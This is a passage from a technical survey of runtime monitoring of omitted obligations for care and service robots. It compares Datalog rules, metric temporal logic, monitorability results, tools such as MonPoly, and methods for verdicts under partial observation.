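The comparison also takes place at a single moment. Mirani assumes that every obligation takes effect immediately, so a robot that is still dialling is already in violation. *Extending FRET with SLEEC Rules*, the group's 2026 conference paper on inference and monitoring, also excludes time limits. Mirani and colleagues explain that it lacks *scopes* as well, which confine a rule to a certain mode of operation. An engineer could still limit a rule to the robot's night mode by adding night mode as a condition, but there is no equally simple way to express a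 deadline.

### Prohibitions need a different rule

Mirani describes the monitoring rule as a template for every obligation. The window rule in the same paper includes the obligation not_open, for a user who is underdressed. The template would turn it into this:

```
violation_of_not_open(w) :- not_open(w), !observed_not_open(w).
```

Ordinary sensors don't record that a robot has refrained from opening a window, so the fact observed_not_open would never appear in the data, and the monitor would derive a violation whenever the prohibition applied. It would issue the same warning whether the robot rightly left the window shut or opened it in front of an undressed resident, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warning.

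A prohibition needs a rule that looks for the forbidden action:

```
violation_of_not_open(w) :- not_open(w), observed_open(w).
```

Now the monitor is silent while the window stays shut and warns if the robot opens it. An engineer who prefers to keep the template can get the same result by defining the missing observation, observed_not_open, to hold for any window the robot has not opened. Either way, someone has to mark which obligations are prohibitions, because the program treats the "not" in a name as ordinary letters. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* defines positive and negative obligations separately in its rule language.

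With the corrected rule, lost records cause the opposite error. The monitor raises false alarms about duties to act, for example when the log loses the robot's call for help. It also misses real violations of prohibitions, such as the opening of a forbidden window, when the log loses the record of them. If the log is unreliable, a team that sees few warnings about prohibitions therefore can't conclude that the robot respects them.

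eFLINT also keeps the two kinds of violation apart, but it starts from a different default. In the version by Esterhuyse and colleagues, a duty violation occurs when a duty is in force and its violation condition holds. An action violation occurs when someone performs an action that is not enabled, so an action needs permission before anyone performs it. This suits access to medical data. If a robot's monitor used the same default, it would report every movement that the SLEEC rules failed to mention.

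Datalog will also derive both open and not_open for the same window if the rules conflict. Mirani and colleagues assume that the rules are consistent, which leaves that check to the tools that engineers use before deployment. A monitor can add a cheap safeguard of its own:

```
conflict(w) :- open(w), not_open(w).
```

When the robot can't avoid a violation, this tells staff that the fault lies in the rules.

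### Matching an action to an obligation

The rule for callSupport has nothing in its brackets, so any call counts. Most obligations concern a particular object or person, and the monitor must check that the action concerned the same one:

```
violation_of_open(w) :- open(w), !observed_open(w).
```

If Rosa asks the robot to open the west window and it opens the east one, this rule reports an omission. Without w, the rule would treat opening the east window as fulfilling her request.

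The program must also distinguish between users. The first program in Mirani and colleagues' 2024 paper records that someone has asked for the window to be open, but not who asked. This makes no difference with one user. But if Rosa is dressed and asks for the window to be open, while another resident, Leo, is undressed and has asked for nothing, the program applies Rosa's request to both of them. If both are calm, it derives open because of Rosa and not_open because of Leo. The version in the team's timing experiment fixes this by recording the user, the robot and the window in each request and obligation.

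An appendix to Troquard and colleagues' paper gives an example of one rule that creates obligations to two people. A machine at a post office calls customers in order of arrival. Customers can agree in advance to let people with a certain disability go first, and people with that disability can ask for priority. Ana has number 3, Bob has 4, and Luc, who is blind and has asked for priority, has 5. When the machine reaches number 3, it must call Luc and thank Ana, who had agreed to give way to blind people. A monitor that checked only for one call and one thank-you would not detect the omission if the machine called Luc and then thanked him instead of Ana.

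The record should also show who acted. Suppose a nurse opens a window that the robot must keep shut. If observed_open comes from a contact sensor on the frame, the monitor will wrongly attribute the violation to the robot. Now suppose Rosa has asked for the window to be opened and the robot is obliged to open it, but the nurse does so instead. The rule writers have to decide whether the nurse's action releases the robot from its obligation. It probably should for a window, but not for a rule that requires the robot itself to check on a patient.

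Engineers must also decide whether the monitor should count attempts or effects as actions. A robot might send the command to open a window that is jammed. A monitor that counts commands will miss the omission, while one that counts only opened windows will warn about a robot that did everything it could. For an emergency call the effect matters more, since an unanswered call brings no help. Recording both is still useful, because a command without an effect suggests broken equipment, while the absence of both suggests that the robot's control software never attempted the action.

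One action can also count towards two obligations. Suppose one rule requires the robot to call support when the room is too hot, and another when the user falls. If both apply, Datalog derives the same fact, callSupport, twice and stores it once, so a single call satisfies both rules. This is fine if the robot mentions both problems. If it reports only the heat, nobody at the support centre knows about the fall, and the monitor reports no violation. Adding the reason as an argument, as in callSupport(fall), lets the monitor check the two obligations separately, as long as the log records what each call was about.

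eFLINT duties carry this kind of detail by design. Bob's duty to notify Amy names Bob as the holder, Amy as the person with the claim, the particular access that created the duty, and a deadline. A notification must specify which duty it fulfils. If Bob opens the X-rays at two different times and sends one notification, the other duty remains.

The reverse case, in which one obligation requires several actions, is easier. When a patient in the rehabilitation centre has physical problems, the robot of De Sanctis and colleagues must announce that the session is over and alert a nurse. Their program represents this as one obligation that switches on two of the robot's capabilities. A monitor should give each capability its own violation rule, because the robot could make the announcement but fail to alert the nurse, which is the more important action.

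### Other ways to compute obligations

Datalog is one of several logic languages that could do this job. Troquard and colleagues had already written the curtain rule in Prolog and in *answer set programming*, using the Clingo solver. For a user who had asked for the curtains to be opened and was distressed, with no record of being dressed, Clingo correctly returned the obligation to open them.

Answer set programming differs from Datalog in how it treats negation that doesn't fall into layers. It looks for *stable models*, which are sets of conclusions that the rules fully support. The rule "p if not p" has no stable model, while the pair "a if not b" and "b if not a" has two, one containing a and the other b. Having several models is useful for puzzles and planning, where each model is a possible solution, but awkward for a monitor. If the robot must call for help in one model and not in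 the other, someone has to decide whether a missing call deserves a warning. A program with layered negation has exactly one stable model, which contains the same conclusions Datalog would draw.

Clingo also allows constraints, such as one that forbids open and not_open from holding together. If the rules derive both, no stable model exists and the solver returns no obligations, even for residents who have nothing to do with the window. The Datalog conflict rule instead reports the conflict, and the rest of the monitor keeps working.

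The extra power can also slow computation. Mirani and colleagues note that general answer set programs are harder to solve than the coNP problem above, and that no procedure can settle every question posed in Prolog. Clingo can also run forever, for example on a rule that keeps nesting a term inside a larger one. These problems need not affect a small, carefully written rule set, but plain Datalog prevents them by design.

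Clingo is more useful before deployment. Esterhuyse and colleagues translate eFLINT into Clingo so that users can search for scenarios as well as check recorded ones. For example, they suggest searching for a scenario in which everyone performs only permitted actions but someone still violates a duty. In robotics, such a scenario would reveal an obligation that the robot could omit without doing anything forbidden.

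The more important difference for a monitor is memory. Mirani's program compares one set of conditions with one set of actions and carries nothing over to the next run. In eFLINT, a duty persists from one state to the next until something ends it, so Bob still has to notify Amy long after closing the X-rays. *Runtime Verification Through Forward Chaining* (Perotti, Boella and d'Avila Garcez, 2014) describes RuleRunner, an older monitor with a simpler form of memory. RuleRunner uses if-then rules much like Datalog's and reads a trace one step at a time. If a required action has not occurred but still could, it marks the requirement as undecided, and a second group of rules schedules another check at the next step. It does not need to store earlier steps, because the list of requirements still being checked contains all the information it needs. When the trace ends, any action that was required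 eventually but has not occurred counts as a failure.

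## When a missing action becomes an omission

The Datalog monitor compares obligations with actions at a single moment, because Mirani makes every obligation take effect immediately. Whoever installs the monitor still has to choose how often it runs, and this choice alone can create or hide a warning.

Take the rule about calling support when the temperature exceeds 30 degrees. Suppose the room is too hot from 12:00:05 to 12:01:25. Each run of the monitor receives the current temperature and the actions logged since the previous run. The three monitors below all start at exactly 12:00 and differ only in how often they run.

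| Interval | The robot calls at 12:00:35 | The robot never calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Seven warnings | Eight warnings |
| 1 minute | No warning | One warning |
| 5 minutes | No warning | No warning |

The ten-second monitor warns three times before the call. It warns four more times afterward because the call has dropped out of the list of recent actions while the room is still hot. Keeping old actions in the list would stop those later warnings, but then yesterday's call would count for today. The five-minute monitor never receives a reading above 30 degrees. The rule sets no definite deadline for the call, so it doesn't settle which monitor is right.

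### Writing a deadline as a formula

Temporal logic can express the missing time limit. Its two basic operators are G, "always from now on", and F, "eventually", meaning now or at some later moment. *Metric* temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. F[0,4] call is true at a given moment if a call takes place then or within the next four units of time. The requirement "whenever the trigger holds, act within d" becomes:

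G(trigger → F[0,d] action)

The care robot's rule about falls, leaving out the user's consent, is G(fall → F[0,4] call), with time measured in minutes. A call three minutes after the fall satisfies the rule, but one after five minutes is too late.

Unlike a fall, which happens at one moment, a room can stay hot for a while, and the formula opens a new window at every moment when the trigger holds. If the robot does nothing, a monitor that evaluates the formula at every log entry can report a separate violation for each entry made while the room is hot. Rule writers who want one warning per failure can use the start of the condition as the trigger, such as the moment when the temperature passes 30 degrees.

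### What a monitor can decide

*Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) defines the monitor's verdict from the events so far and the current time. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "not yet known" otherwise. If the formula requires a call within four minutes of a fall, the verdict is "not yet known" after two minutes without a call. Once four minutes have passed without one, no continuation can put a call inside that window, so the verdict becomes "violated".

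Without the deadline, the monitor can never report an omission, because the call might still happen later. Grosen and colleagues show that the rule "every request is eventually granted" is even harder to monitor, because a monitor can never confirm that it has been satisfied either. Another request may arrive after any number of grants. Every finite trace can continue in ways that satisfy the rule and in ways that violate it, so the verdict stays "not yet known" forever, and they call monitoring such a rule futile.

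A property is *monitorable* if watching a system run can produce a definite verdict on it. Grosen and colleagues call a property strongly monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict, and weakly monitorable if at least one trace leads to one. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define monitorability in the strong sense.

Neither version is quite right for monitoring omissions. "The robot eventually calls" is strongly monitorable, because a call can always still come and settle the matter. But the only definite verdict possible is "satisfied", so a monitor for this property could never report a missing call.

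Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, separate the two directions. A formula is *violation monitorable* if some monitor detects all of its violations and reports no false ones, and *satisfaction monitorable* if the same holds for satisfactions. They also give a test that anyone can apply to an MTL formula by counting negations. The test uses the operator "until", of which F is a special case, and G φ is shorthand for ¬F¬φ. Without a deadline, the rule about falls becomes:

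¬F(fall ∧ ¬F call)

A formula is violation monitorable if every F without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations. The first F here is inside one negation, but the second is inside two, so the formula fails this test. Replacing the second F with F[0,4] makes the formula pass, however deeply its parts are nested, because the test applies only to operators without a time limit.

For satisfaction monitorability, the number of negations has to be even. The first F does not meet this condition, with or without the deadline. This makes sense because the user may fall again tomorrow, so a monitor can never judge the whole rule "satisfied" while the robot is in service. It can judge each individual obligation satisfied, so a useful monitor gives a verdict on each fall and the corresponding call instead of on the rule.

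Engineers sometimes specify a requirement directly as a *timed automaton*, a state machine with clocks. Grosen and colleagues prove that a program can always determine whether such a requirement is monitorable if the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each event leads to only one next state. They also prove that no program can do this for every nondeterministic automaton.

All these definitions consider infinite continuations, some of which are physically impossible. For example, events could occur at 12:03, 12:03:30, 12:03:45 and so on, with each gap half the previous one, so that infinitely many occur before 12:04. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) shows that allowing such continuations can change a monitor's verdict. It excludes them by combining the property with an automaton that accepts only traces in which time eventually passes every bound.

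### Why the monitor needs a clock

An omission becomes certain when a deadline passes, even if no event occurs at that moment. Grosen and colleagues illustrate this with a requirement that event a occur within 10 units of time and event b not occur within 20. If a occurs at time 3 and an unrelated event occurs at time 7, the verdict at time 7 is "not yet known". At time 22 the verdict is "satisfied", although no event has occurred since time 7.

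A monitor that runs only when an event arrives will report omissions late. Suppose the user falls at 12:00, the robot freezes, and the next event comes from the front door when a relative visits at 17:40. Only then does the monitor report an omission that was certain shortly after 12:04. A crashed robot produces few events, so the delay is likely to be longest in some of the worst failures.

MonPoly is a tool that checks event streams against metric temporal formulas. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains that it postpones evaluating a formula about the future until it has read the entries for the relevant period, so it cannot report an omission if the stream stops. An engineer can get around this by adding regular clock entries to the stream. If a call is due by 12:04, MonPoly needs an entry later than 12:04 to determine that the call was omitted, because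 it allows several entries with the same time and another 12:04 entry could still contain the call.

Mackey (2023), in *Early Detection of Business Rule Violations*, describes a small machine in which the clock does all the work. A cloud-computing company must schedule a machine for each customer request on the same day or within the next three days. The monitor has five states and moves once a day, whether or not anything happened:

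- State 1 means that no request is waiting. A day with a request and no scheduling leads to state 2.
- From state 2, each further day without scheduling leads to the next state, through 3 and 4 to 5.
- Scheduling on any day before state 5 leads back to state 1.
- State 5 means that the company has broken the rule, and the monitor stays there.

If a request arrives on Monday and nothing has been scheduled by the end of Thursday, the monitor enters state 5. The monitor treats a day without events as an input. New requests do not restart the count, so the oldest request sets the deadline.

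Running the monitor at fixed intervals wastes computation when deadlines are far apart. Grosen and colleagues propose that whenever the monitor reports "not yet known", it also report the shortest time after which a definite verdict is possible. One minute after the fall, if no call has been made, that time is three minutes. The monitor can set a timer for the deadline and process only new events until then. Grosen and colleagues prove that this time is computable for deterministic timed automata.

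A similar problem arises at the end of a log. By default, MonPoly adds a final entry with the latest time it can represent, and so assumes that nothing happened afterwards. If someone copies the robot's log two minutes after a fall and checks it, MonPoly will report a missing call, even if the robot made the call a minute later. Users can switch this behaviour off, which leaves obligations still pending at the end of the log undecided.

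### Violations that are certain before the deadline

An omission can become unavoidable well before the last deadline in a rule. Mackey calls a violation *potential* while some future events could still repair it and *permanent* once no future events could repair it. Early detection means reporting the violation as soon as it becomes permanent.

In Mackey's main example, a customer gets approval for a rented machine on day 6 and reserves it on day 8. The rule requires the customer to pay within three days of the approval, and to launch the machine within seven days of the reservation and within four days of the payment. The reservation alone would allow a launch as late as day 15. But if day 9 ends without a payment, the customer has already broken the rule, so there is no need to wait until day 15. If the customer pays on day 9, the launch is due by day 13, the earlier of the two launch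 deadlines. Mackey's algorithm recalculates these deadlines as each event arrives.

Rules can also combine to make a violation unavoidable. In the example from Feng and colleagues described earlier, a ban on opening the curtains lasts until the deadline for opening them. If the curtains are still closed when the ban begins, the violation is already certain, but a monitor that handles each rule separately won't report it until the deadline 30 minutes later.

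Finding every such case is impossible in general. Mackey proves that a program able to do so could also decide whether a set of rules can be satisfied, and that this would solve the halting problem, which no program can solve for every input. Finding every case becomes possible if the rules are *acyclic*, meaning that their dependencies on one another never form a loop. Mackey's implementation for acyclic rules can handle thousands of events per second, far more than a care robot's rules would generate.

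Basin, Krstić and colleagues write in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* that MonPoly and related monitors use the time limits in a formula to estimate how long they might need to wait. The estimate can be too long, so these monitors eventually report every violation, but not always as early as possible. For a single obligation with a single deadline, the extra delay is small.

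Even a perfect early detector can infer only what follows from the rules and the log. If the robot needs three minutes to cross the building and has two minutes left, the omission is practically certain, but the detector can't report it unless someone has added the travel time as a rule.

### Waking a patient at mealtime

One rule that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote for the rehabilitation centre has a deadline and a *fallback obligation*, which arises when the robot fails to meet an earlier one. The rule applies at mealtime, from 12:30 to 13:00. If the patient is asleep, the robot must gently wake them within 5 minutes. If it fails to do so, it must alert the nurse. Exceptions cover a patient in REM sleep, whom the robot must not wake, and a patient at risk of low blood sugar.

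Suppose neither of those exceptions applies, the patient is asleep when mealtime begins, and the robot does nothing all day. A monitor that gives a separate verdict on each obligation would produce this:

| Time | Wake the patient | Alert the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:30 | Not yet known | Not owed |
| 12:33 | Not yet known | Not owed |
| 12:35 | Not yet known | Not owed |
| Just after 12:35 | Violated | Not yet known |
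| 12:50 | Violated | Not yet known |
| 13:00 | Violated | Not yet known |
| Midnight | Violated | Not yet known |

The monitor correctly reports the missed wake-up, but it never reports the missing alert because the rule sets no deadline for alerting the nurse. The missing alert is the worse failure, since the nurse was there to deal with the missed wake-up.

The deadline could not have been written in the rule's original notation, because the grammar allows only an action after the word "otherwise", without a time limit. The paper describes the grammar as a conceptual sketch, not a finished language, and its robot prototype does not yet implement time limits of any sort, so the grammar would be easy to change now.

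It is better to give the alert an explicit time limit. If the robot has one minute to send it, the monitor can report the second omission just after 12:36. Mirani instead reads a bare action as due immediately. The alert would then be overdue the instant it became an obligation, and even a prompt robot would get a warning. If the deadline were the end of mealtime, the monitor would wait until 13:00 to report that nobody had told the nurse.

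The patient's condition can change during the five-minute window. Suppose the patient enters REM sleep at 12:33. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* uses a semantics that checks an obligation's condition only when the rule is triggered, and at 12:30 the patient was not in REM sleep. A monitor built on that semantics would report an omission after 12:35, although waking the patient from REM sleep would have gone against the purpose of the exception. At 12:33, a monitor that recomputed the obligations every minute would instead drop the duty to wake the patient. Rule writers can settle this by listing the events that cancel a pending obligation, which here would include REM sleep and the patient waking up unaided.

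### Can temporal logic express a fallback?

The obvious way to write the whole mealtime rule joins the two obligations with "or", where ∨ is the sign for "or":

G(asleep → F[0,5] wake ∨ F alert)

This formula is worse than one with no fallback, even though the fallback was meant to protect the patient. The operator in front of "alert" has no time limit, so an alert at any time in the future would satisfy the formula, and no finite trace can violate it. A monitor for this formula therefore gives no warning even after 12:35, whereas a monitor for the wake-up alone would have given one.

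Giving the alert a deadline makes violations detectable again, but the formula is still true whether the robot wakes the patient or lets them sleep and alerts the nurse. Feng and colleagues treat such a sequence as an *obligation chain* and count the rule as fulfilled if the chain is. That is reasonable for checking whether rules conflict, but a monitor that reported only on the chain would not show that a robot had never managed to wake anyone.

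Guido Governatori made a broader case against temporal logic in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2015). The paper imagines a privacy law that forbids collecting medical information without a court order, but accepts immediate destruction of the information as a defence. It also forbids collecting other personal information unless the collector is permitted to collect medical information. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds and immediately destroys the medical information. The company has a defence for collecting the medical information but never had permission, so it collected the other personal information illegally. A temporal formula that accepts the medical collection as lawful can miss the difference between a defence and permission, and so approve the other collection too.

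The natural reply is that the fault lies in the encoding. Temporal logic describes what happens and when, and it has no built-in notion of being obliged or permitted. An engineer can add those notions as ordinary symbols and write a separate formula for each obligation. For the mealtime rule, with one minute for the alert, this gives:

G(asleep → F[0,5] wake)

G(asleep ∧ ¬F[0,5] wake → F[5,6] alert)

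A robot that lets the patient sleep and alerts the nurse at 12:35:30 violates the first formula and satisfies the second. Together, these results accurately describe what it did. Permission in the privacy example can likewise have its own symbol, which depends on the court order, not on whether the company escaped punishment.

This reply seems sufficient for monitoring. A monitor that infers obligations from rules already has a symbol for each obligation and each violation, so it can treat the missed wake-up as the trigger for the alert. Governatori's objection is stronger against anyone who wants a single formula to define lawful behaviour. Accepting the reply also means that the logic no longer guards against mistakes in the added symbols.

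The second formula does not count early alerts. If the robot alerts the nurse at 12:32 without trying to wake the patient, the alert comes before the window from 12:35 to 12:36, so the formula requires another alert during that window. Changing F[5,6] to F[0,6] would accept the early alert, but the nurses would need to decide whether it should count.

### Tools that handle time

MonPoly can monitor both formulas on a running system. It searches for violations, so its user enters the negation of each requirement. If the log records an event asleep(u) when mealtime begins and patient u is asleep, these two lines find the missed wake-ups and the missing alerts:

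```
asleep(u) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,5m] wake(u)

(asleep(u) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,5m] wake(u))
  AND NOT EVENTUALLY[5m,6m] EXISTS n. alert(n,u)
```

The words "EXISTS n" mean that an alert to any nurse is enough. Basin and colleagues explain why they matter with a similar rule, that a manager must approve each published report within six days. Without those words, MonPoly would have to list every manager who failed to approve the report. That list would be infinite because the tool assumes an unlimited supply of possible names, so MonPoly rejects the formula. An omission often has no particular culprit, and the monitor can identify only the report that lacks approval or the patient whom nobody was told about.

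MonPoly also rejects any "eventually" without an upper limit, so it would reject "alert the nurse" without a deadline at the start, rather than accept the rule and never report a violation. It labels each violation with the time of the trigger, so staff would receive the warning after 12:35, marked 12:30. The tool has checked much larger logs than a robot's, including more than 26 billion events from two years of logs at Google, which the team split into slices and checked in parallel.

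VeriMon accepts a similar language and comes with a computer-checked proof that its algorithm is correct. Basin and colleagues report that their verified monitors run more slowly than the optimised ones, but can be used to check the optimised monitors by comparing results. Zingg, Krstić and colleagues extended VeriMon and its proof in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* so that users can combine rules with temporal formulas. An engineer could therefore derive obligations from rules, much as in Datalog, and give them deadlines in the same specification.

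FRET approaches timing from the side of the person writing the requirement. In SLEECinFRET, Mirani and colleagues let each obligation in a rule carry one of ten timing options, where earlier SLEEC tools had only "within". Four of them matter most for omissions:

| Option | When a missing action becomes a violation |
|---|---|
| immediately | At the trigger |
| within a time limit | When the limit has passed |
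| before a condition | When the condition occurs first |
| eventually | Never on a finite trace, unless something else ends the wait |

A "before" deadline suits the traffic warden, who has to act before leaving the scene. A rule can also have a scope, such as a mode of operation. If the action has to occur within that scope, the end of the scope can set a deadline for an "eventually" obligation that would otherwise have none.

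The York tools use tock-CSP, a language for describing processes. It treats the passing of each unit of time as an event, called a tock. A deadline limits how many tocks can occur before the required action. Before deployment, the model checker can search a design for behaviour that exceeds this limit. Because tock-CSP represents time in whole units, the engineer has to choose a unit short enough for the shortest deadline.

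| | Deadlines | Fallback obligations | Monitors a running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog monitor | No | No | Yes |
| SLEECinFRET | Yes | No | No |
| York tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| MonPoly and VeriMon | Yes | Written by hand | Yes |

The Datalog monitor and SLEECinFRET, as described in the 2026 papers, are more alike than they appear in the table. SLEECinFRET turns each SLEEC rule into ordinary FRET requirements, and FRET translates those into metric temporal formulas about either the future or the past. Formulas about the past suit a running monitor because it can evaluate them from what it has already recorded. For instance, a late call becomes "the user fell more than four minutes ago and there has been no call since".

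In November 2026, Amara and colleagues made the remaining step easier by publishing a translation from standard MTL into their own more expressive logic, which they already had a tool to translate into monitors. The translation covers the formula for a deadline, and their negation test identifies in advance the rules for which a monitor could never report an omission. Each fallback obligation would still need its own formula, and whoever writes the rule would have to supply the deadline.

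## When the monitor cannot see everything

A deadline determines when the monitor stops waiting, but the verdict can still be wrong if the record is incomplete. As in the earlier examples, the monitor raises a false alarm if the record of a call is lost, and it misses an omission if a fall goes undetected and the robot doesn't call.

A carer who follows up the false alarm will soon find that the call went through, and the engineers will learn that their log loses calls. When the monitor misses an omission, it raises no warning, so nobody has anything to follow up. A team that improves its monitor by reviewing warnings will therefore tend to fix its logging but not the gaps that make the monitor miss omissions.

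*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) attributes errors of this kind to confusing the absence of a fact with its negation. The remedy is to give each fact two symbols, such as "the sensors show a fall" and "the sensors show that nobody has fallen". If neither is true, the monitor lacks the information, and its program can handle that case separately.

An improved rule can also depend on something the monitor can't observe. Calinescu and colleagues realised that an unresponsive person cannot agree to an emergency call, so they revised the care robot's rule to cover that case. The robot then had to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the user responds. A monitor for the revised rule also needs to receive the user's response status to determine whether the robot still has to wait for consent.

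A monitor may still detect an unsensed trigger through its consequences. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* call a hidden event *diagnosable* if an observer can always eventually work out that it happened. A fall in a room without sensors might be diagnosable because the resident doesn't come to lunch. However, the delay can be long, and the notes include an example in which it has no limit. For the four-minute rule, detecting a fall at lunchtime is almost as bad as missing it entirely.

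### Inferring actions from their effects

A monitor can sometimes infer an action it did not observe by comparing the state of the world before and after the action. If a robot must bring a resident a glass of water and the camera misses the delivery, a glass on the bedside table that was not there before may be enough to show that the robot brought it.

In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm. They describe each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. The monitor keeps a list of facts that are certainly true or certainly false and treats everything else as unknown. They also assume that only the agents' actions change the world, and that each agent performs exactly one action per step.

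Their example has three robots in a building with six offices, *a* to *f*. A rule forbids a robot from entering an office that another robot occupies. Robot 1 starts in *a*, robot 2 in *d* and robot 3 in *e*. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | *a* to *b*, on camera | *d* to *a* | *e* to *a* |
| Second step | *b* to *c*, on camera | *a* to *e* | *a* to *b*, on camera |

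The monitor reconstructs the first step as follows:

1. It records the effect of the one move it observed, which put robot 1 in *b*. The new positions of the other robots are unknown.
2. It observes the second step. Robot 3 leaves *a*, so it must have been there when the first step ended.
3. For each robot it did not observe, it lists the moves that fit the facts before and after. Robot 3 could have left *e* for *a*, *d* or *f*, but only *a* fits. Robot 2 could have left *d* for *a* or *e*.
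4. Where only one move remains, it adds that move to the record. Robot 3 went from *e* to *a*.
5. It checks the rule. Robot 3 entered *a* while robot 1 was there, which is a violation. Robot 2 also broke the rule, because *a* and *e* both had a robot in them. The monitor can report this without establishing which office robot 2 entered.

A monitor that used only the camera footage would have reported neither violation.

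The algorithm has two versions. Full reconstruction tries every combination of moves by the unobserved robots and keeps the moves that appear in all consistent combinations, so its running time grows exponentially. The approximate version considers each robot separately, as in the steps above, and runs in polynomial time. Criado and Such tested it in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots moving at random. The figures are the shares of violations each monitor detected.

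| Corridors with cameras | Observed moves only | With approximate reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

In buildings small enough for full reconstruction, the approximate and full versions did about equally well. The gap between them was wider in a second set of simulations, which used randomly generated actions that could depend on one another. In small scenarios where the monitor had a 40% chance of observing each action, it detected 32% of violations without reconstruction, 45% with the approximate version and 56% with the full one.

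These results are less encouraging for omissions than they look. The office rule is a prohibition, and the results for the second set don't separate prohibitions from obligations. Some of the omissions in that set were also easy to detect, because the monitor could always recognise an idle agent and agents were idle only when they had no available action.

Obligations are harder to monitor because one observation is enough to show that an agent fulfilled an obligation, but not that it omitted one. Criado and Such define an obligation as violated only if the monitor has established what every agent did and none of those actions was the required one. If an agent can do only one thing per step, observing that a robot was crossing a corridor establishes that it was not making a call. A real robot can do both at once, so Criado and Such suggest treating each part that acts as a separate agent.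 The monitor would then have to establish what the phone was doing, rather than the wheels.

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) similarly adds assumptions about the system to help a monitor for timed requirements reach a verdict. But a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong verdict. If the model assumes that only the robot can bring the glass of water, and a visitor brings it instead, the monitor will wrongly report that the robot delivered it.

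### Replacing a rule with one the monitor can check

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) changes the rule rather than the sensors. In one example, a university requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assessment.

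The replacement has to be a rule that nobody can break without also breaking the original. A monitor for it misses some violations but makes no false accusations. The best approximation is the one that misses the fewest. For an obligation, Alechina and colleagues prove that three changes produce it:

- Narrow the trigger to the cases in which the monitor can be certain of it.
- Widen the required action to include anything that might be it.
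- Postpone the deadline until it has certainly passed.

Suppose a monitor for the rule about falls can detect falls only in the living room. It can detect that the robot's phone is in use but not which number it dialled, and its clock shows only hours and minutes.

| | Original rule | Best approximation | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The resident falls | The resident falls in the living room | Falls elsewhere |
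| Action | Call emergency support | Make any phone call | A call to the wrong number |
| Deadline | Four minutes have passed | The clock reads five minutes later than at the fall | Some calls that come slightly late |

The deadline moves to five minutes because of rounding. If the resident falls at 12:00:50, the clock changes to 12:04 after three minutes and ten seconds. Four minutes are certain to have passed only when it shows 12:05.

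Alechina and colleagues chose this direction because they had penalties in mind and wanted to avoid punishing agents unfairly. But when a resident may have fallen, an unnecessary phone call to check does far less harm than missing a fall. Reversing all three changes would produce a rule that applies whenever a fall is possible, accepts only a call that is certainly to emergency support, and sets the deadline at the earliest moment when four minutes might have passed. A monitor for this rule would miss no omissions, but it would give false alarms.

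An engineer could check the robot against both the lenient and the strict version of the rule. If the robot breaks the lenient version, it has certainly failed to meet its obligation, and if it satisfies the strict version, it has certainly complied. In every other case, the engineer can't tell from the available observations whether the robot complied.

### When the right verdict is "unknown"

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor must sometimes leave open whether a violation occurred. The proof concerns systems where an attacker can block messages, and violations that can be detected only by combining reports from several machines. Suppose a machine reports a crucial event but the attacker blocks the message. The monitor then receives the same data as it would if the event had never happened, so if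 it must give a definite answer by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. The same reasoning applies to a missing call, because the robot may have made the call even though no record of it arrived.

In their remedy, each machine numbers its log entries and regularly sends a short report with its latest entry number and the time, so the monitor can detect gaps. Suppose the phone's log works this way, the call was due by 12:04, and the entries received by 12:05 don't include a call.

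| Entries received | Latest report from the phone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 57 | Entry 57 was the latest at 12:04:30 | Violated |
| 1 to 55, and 57 | Entry 57 was the latest at 12:04:30 | Unknown, because entry 56 may be the call |
| 1 to 56 | Entry 57 was the latest at 12:04:30 | Unknown, because entry 57 may be the call |
| 1 to 57 | None since 12:01 | Unknown, because there may be newer entries |

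The numbering alone would not reveal the loss in the third row, since no later entry shows the gap. With the reports, the monitor can check whether the log is complete. This check still relies on the assumption that the phone records its own calls accurately.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-drone surveillance mission planned by a language model. A monitor that used whatever data arrived reported all clear during three of nine incidents, while the new method did so in none. Without the entry numbers, the new method gave one false all-clear, and without an independent clock to detect silent drones, it gave two.

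Even with every event report switched on, the monitor returned "unknown" at 26 of 69 checks in a test where two of the three runs contained faults. The short event reports took up only 24 of the 364 bytes that each drone sent per interval. Leaving them out reduced traffic by less than 7% but produced 25 false all-clears.

In one of their tests, each drone is obliged to observe its own sector, and one drone goes silent. If it left the mission, its sector is uncovered, but if someone jammed its radio, it may still have observed the sector. A monitor that treated silence as departure gave 24 false all-clears. A monitor that assumed the drone was still on duty left 27 checks undecided, although the departure had already settled them. Both problems disappeared when drones had to record their departures in the same numbered log.

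In their system, a verdict of "no violation" becomes "unknown" whenever data are missing, but a reported violation stands because it is based on events the monitor received. A monitor for omissions reports a violation when an expected event does not arrive, so incomplete data should also turn "violated" into "unknown". "No violation" should still become "unknown" when the missing data could include the event that triggers the obligation.

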